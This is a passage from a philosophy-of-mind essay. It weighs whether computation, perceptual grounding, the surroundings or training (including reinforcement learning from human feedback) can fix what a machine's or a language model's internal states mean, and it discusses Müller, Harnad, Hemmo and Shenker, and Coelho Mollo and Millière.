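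He adds that a computer is worse off than the person in Searle's Chinese Room, who understands the English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it. He argues that a machine *will* not acquire meaning, even if it could, because it has no desire to. He suggests that desire may be what computation lacks.

The example of gold is good evidence that speakers' intentions help determine what words in a shared language mean, but weaker evidence about the internal states of animals and machines, which nobody uses to communicate. Müller's challenge is to describe a causal chain that leads to meaning without any mental step. Selection and learning might provide one, because they favour some causes over others. Suppose a state helps an animal survive because of its connection with water, and its connection with mud makes no difference. We then have a reason to say the state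 concerns water, although the animal never intended this.

A computationalist who thinks evolution built some meaning into the mind can accept Müller's conclusion that a computational mind needs inborn meaning. The conclusion would be a problem only for a computationalist who thinks all meaning is learned.

### Grounding symbols in perception

Harnad's proposal to tie symbols to perception uses two kinds of internal representation. Iconic representations preserve the patterns that objects produce on the senses, and categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish one category, such as horses, from other things. The symbol "horse" then names whatever its categorical representation picks out. Someone who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description. Harnad thought that neural networks were well suited to learning the features, while a symbol system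 could combine the names.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière object that this ties one kind of representation to another and doesn't explain how either comes to be about horses. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. Engineers use the recordings to train a network to predict the next few seconds of a person's experience. Its representation of the word "football" would have rich links to patterns for kicking and for the sound of a ball, but the network would never have interacted with a ball. They conclude that links between words and sensory patterns are not enough to explain what the words are about.

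Harnad can reply that his learner has real horses in front of it, so the causes run from the horse to the symbol. This is fair, but the problem of the bent coin remains. If the detector also responds to a cow at dusk, we need a reason to call that a mistake rather than a correct detection of something that is either a horse or a cow at dusk. More cameras won't provide that reason, because they would only add more causes.

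### Whether the surroundings can settle the matter

Hemmo and Shenker argue that no interaction with the surroundings could single out one computation. They start from the fact that a physical system has countless features at any moment, such as its temperature, its total energy or whether a lamp is lit. Each feature groups the system's exact physical states in a different way, and they hold that, in physics, all these groupings are equally real.

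The dispenser illustrates their point. Current in the lamps' wires moves the levers, so the dispenser responds to whether each lamp is lit. The lamps also warm its casing, by an amount that depends on how brightly they burn. The dispenser therefore interacts with two features of the box, and no physical fact makes the levers relevant and the casing irrelevant. Adding the customer, who cares about coins, doesn't settle the matter, because the customer is another physical system, and some of the customer's features respond to the warmth. Each time we add a system to choose between interactions, we need another to choose between the added system's features.

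Hemmo and Shenker think this regress can end only in an observer whose mental states are identical to certain physical features of the brain. If seeing three coins is identical to a particular feature of the customer's brain, the customer sees the features of the dispenser that interact with it, and nothing further is needed to select them. Hemmo and Shenker accept that, as a consequence, a computational description of the brain is only a convenience. They also reject Putnam's original reason for preferring computationalism, which was that creatures with different physical states could share a kind of mental state.

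The regress arises because Hemmo and Shenker look for the choice in present interactions. A defender of functions would look at history instead. Engineers kept the connection to the levers because it returned customers' coins, but they could have insulated the casing without losing anything. The two interactions may be equally real without explaining equally well why the machine has the parts it does. Hemmo and Shenker could reply that "engineer" and "customer" also pick out features that interest us because of how our senses work. But biologists rely on similar groupings when they say that hearts exist because they pump blood. If that explanation is true no matter who gives it, some groupings explain more than others independently of any observer.

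Their own solution raises the related question of why one of a brain's features is an experience and another is not, if all of them are equally real. They answer that there is a fact about which features are identical to which experiences. That may be so, but a computationalist could claim that there is a similar basic fact about one of the brain's computations. Neither claim provides a way to identify the right feature or computation.

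Hemmo and Shenker also argue that theories other than the identity theory bring in non-physical facts. If human pain and octopus pain have no physical feature in common, something else must make them both pain, perhaps a list of all the physical states that count as pain. But if the list itself isn't physical, someone who knew every physical fact still couldn't tell which states were on it. The same would apply to whatever determines which part of the surroundings fixes a computation.

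This objection is strong against anyone who treats membership of a mental or functional kind as basic, but weaker if members of the kind share a causal or historical pattern. An electrical dispenser and a hydraulic one have different parts, but each returns as many coins as it receives, and each may contain a part that engineers kept for that reason. Someone who knew every physical fact, including those about the past, could work this out. Hemmo and Shenker might answer that such a pattern is itself a physical feature, so the two machines don't differ in the relevant respect. A computationalist can agree, provided that physical features may include relations and history. The two sides would still disagree about whether the features that make something a mind all lie within the brain and body.

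Finally, they offer the externalist a choice between the identity theory and behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists only in how one behaves or would behave. Suppose we fix a computation by its inputs and outputs alone. Putnam showed that if an object behaves as though it were running a program, we can match its internal states to the program's states. Running the program would then be nothing more than behaving that way. But the proof uses the permissive kind of matching that Chalmers rejected. If each part of the computation must have its own physical part, we may find, on opening the machine, that it doesn't run the program even though it behaves perfectly. An externalist who adds this requirement can use the surroundings to choose among the remaining readings without becoming a behaviourist.

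### Functions acquired by training

Engineers train a language model rather than specifying every connection in it. Some philosophers think that training can give a machine functions, as selection and learning do for an animal. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued in 2023 that training can give language models functions that concern the world.

They begin with a language model's immediate function, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The standard of success lies entirely within text. But a second stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adds other standards. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question according to norms such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Engineers then train another model to predict these rankings, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

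Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that making true statements becomes one of the model's functions, because truthfulness depends on how things are. When the model produces a false statement, it fails at that function and so misrepresents the world. They add that frequent errors would not undermine this conclusion. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack. They stress that they are not claiming that the model understands anything or knows what it means.

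A case like the bent coin arises if most of the people who rank a model's answers believe a popular myth. They rank the myth above the truth, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it. The model has then succeeded if its function is to win approval, but failed if its function is to tell the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that approval mattered only as a sign of truth, because the instructions called for truthful answers. That is a good reason to choose truth as the function, but it depends on instructions that people wrote.

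It doesn't follow that the function belongs only to those people. Alice's teacher also had a standard in mind when correcting her sums, yet nobody concludes that the sums have no meaning of their own. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that the important question is whether a state has meaning of its own now, not whether it got that meaning from someone else. They point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned the word from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

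An encyclopaedia, like a language model, gets its sentences from people who know things, and editors correct its mistakes. Anyone who claims that the model's states have meaning of their own, but that the ink in the book does not, has to identify something the book lacks. The obvious difference is that a trained model uses its internal states to produce answers, and training shaped those states according to how well the answers did. Nothing in the book uses one page to write another. This difference is real, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that meaning requires a conscious reader.

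Training also leaves the choice of language to the people involved. Suppose that everyone who ranked the answers spoke the language HalfManHalfWit imagined, in which English sentences have other meanings, and that each sentence happened to be true in their language whenever it was true in English. They would have given the same rankings and produced a physically identical model. On a historical theory, the two models would still be about different things. Those who accept that biological functions depend on history can accept this too, but they must then agree that the facts that fix the reading lie partly outside the machine.

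Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider models without this second stage of training. A user can show such a model a few colour words with their numerical codes and ask for the code for "cyan". Success depends on what cyan is like, so they think the model temporarily acquires a function that concerns the world. They count this as learning because it resembles the usual adjustment of connections, although no connection changes. But the user sets the task, and the model may answer without finding out whether it was right. If a system's functions depend on what it retained because it worked, one answer to a prompt is a poor example of acquiring a function.

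They suggest that logical words may be easier, since their meaning might lie entirely in their relations to other expressions. The duality of AND and OR makes this doubtful. Suppose a system derives "p" from "p * q". If deriving a sentence means accepting it, the star means "and". If it means rejecting the sentence, the star means "or", because anyone who rejects "p or q" must also reject "p". The system's rules of inference fit both readings. To decide between them, we would have to look at what else the system does with the sentences it derives.

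### What each side has still to show

When an opponent said that natural selection determines which computation a dragonfly's brain performs, HalfManHalfWit conceded that the dragonfly might compute the path of its prey, provided that whatever gave its symbols their meaning was not itself a computation. The opponent readily agreed, since on their view natural selection gave the symbols their meaning. This narrows the dispute, because both could say that the brain computes and that its computing alone doesn't fix the reading.

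This is a problem for computationalists who think the right program is enough for a mind, whatever its history or surroundings. It is less of a problem for those who let history help determine which computation a machine carries out. They can still say that carrying out the right computation makes a mind, but they can't expect to find out which computation a machine carries out by examining the machine alone. They also have to explain, without relying on what somebody wanted, why the relevant history supports a reading in terms of coins rather than counts, and truth rather than approval. And they need to show that a state with such a function can amount to a thought, since the dispenser may have such a state too.

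Opponents have to do more than point out that people built the machine, because people also taught Alice to add. They could try to show that no causal history can set a standard of correctness, but the same argument would cast doubt on whether hearts and eyes have functions. Or they could accept such standards and argue that meaning something requires more. Müller proposes that it requires desire. He would have to explain what a desire has that the dispenser's correcting circuit lacks, and why no computing system could acquire it.
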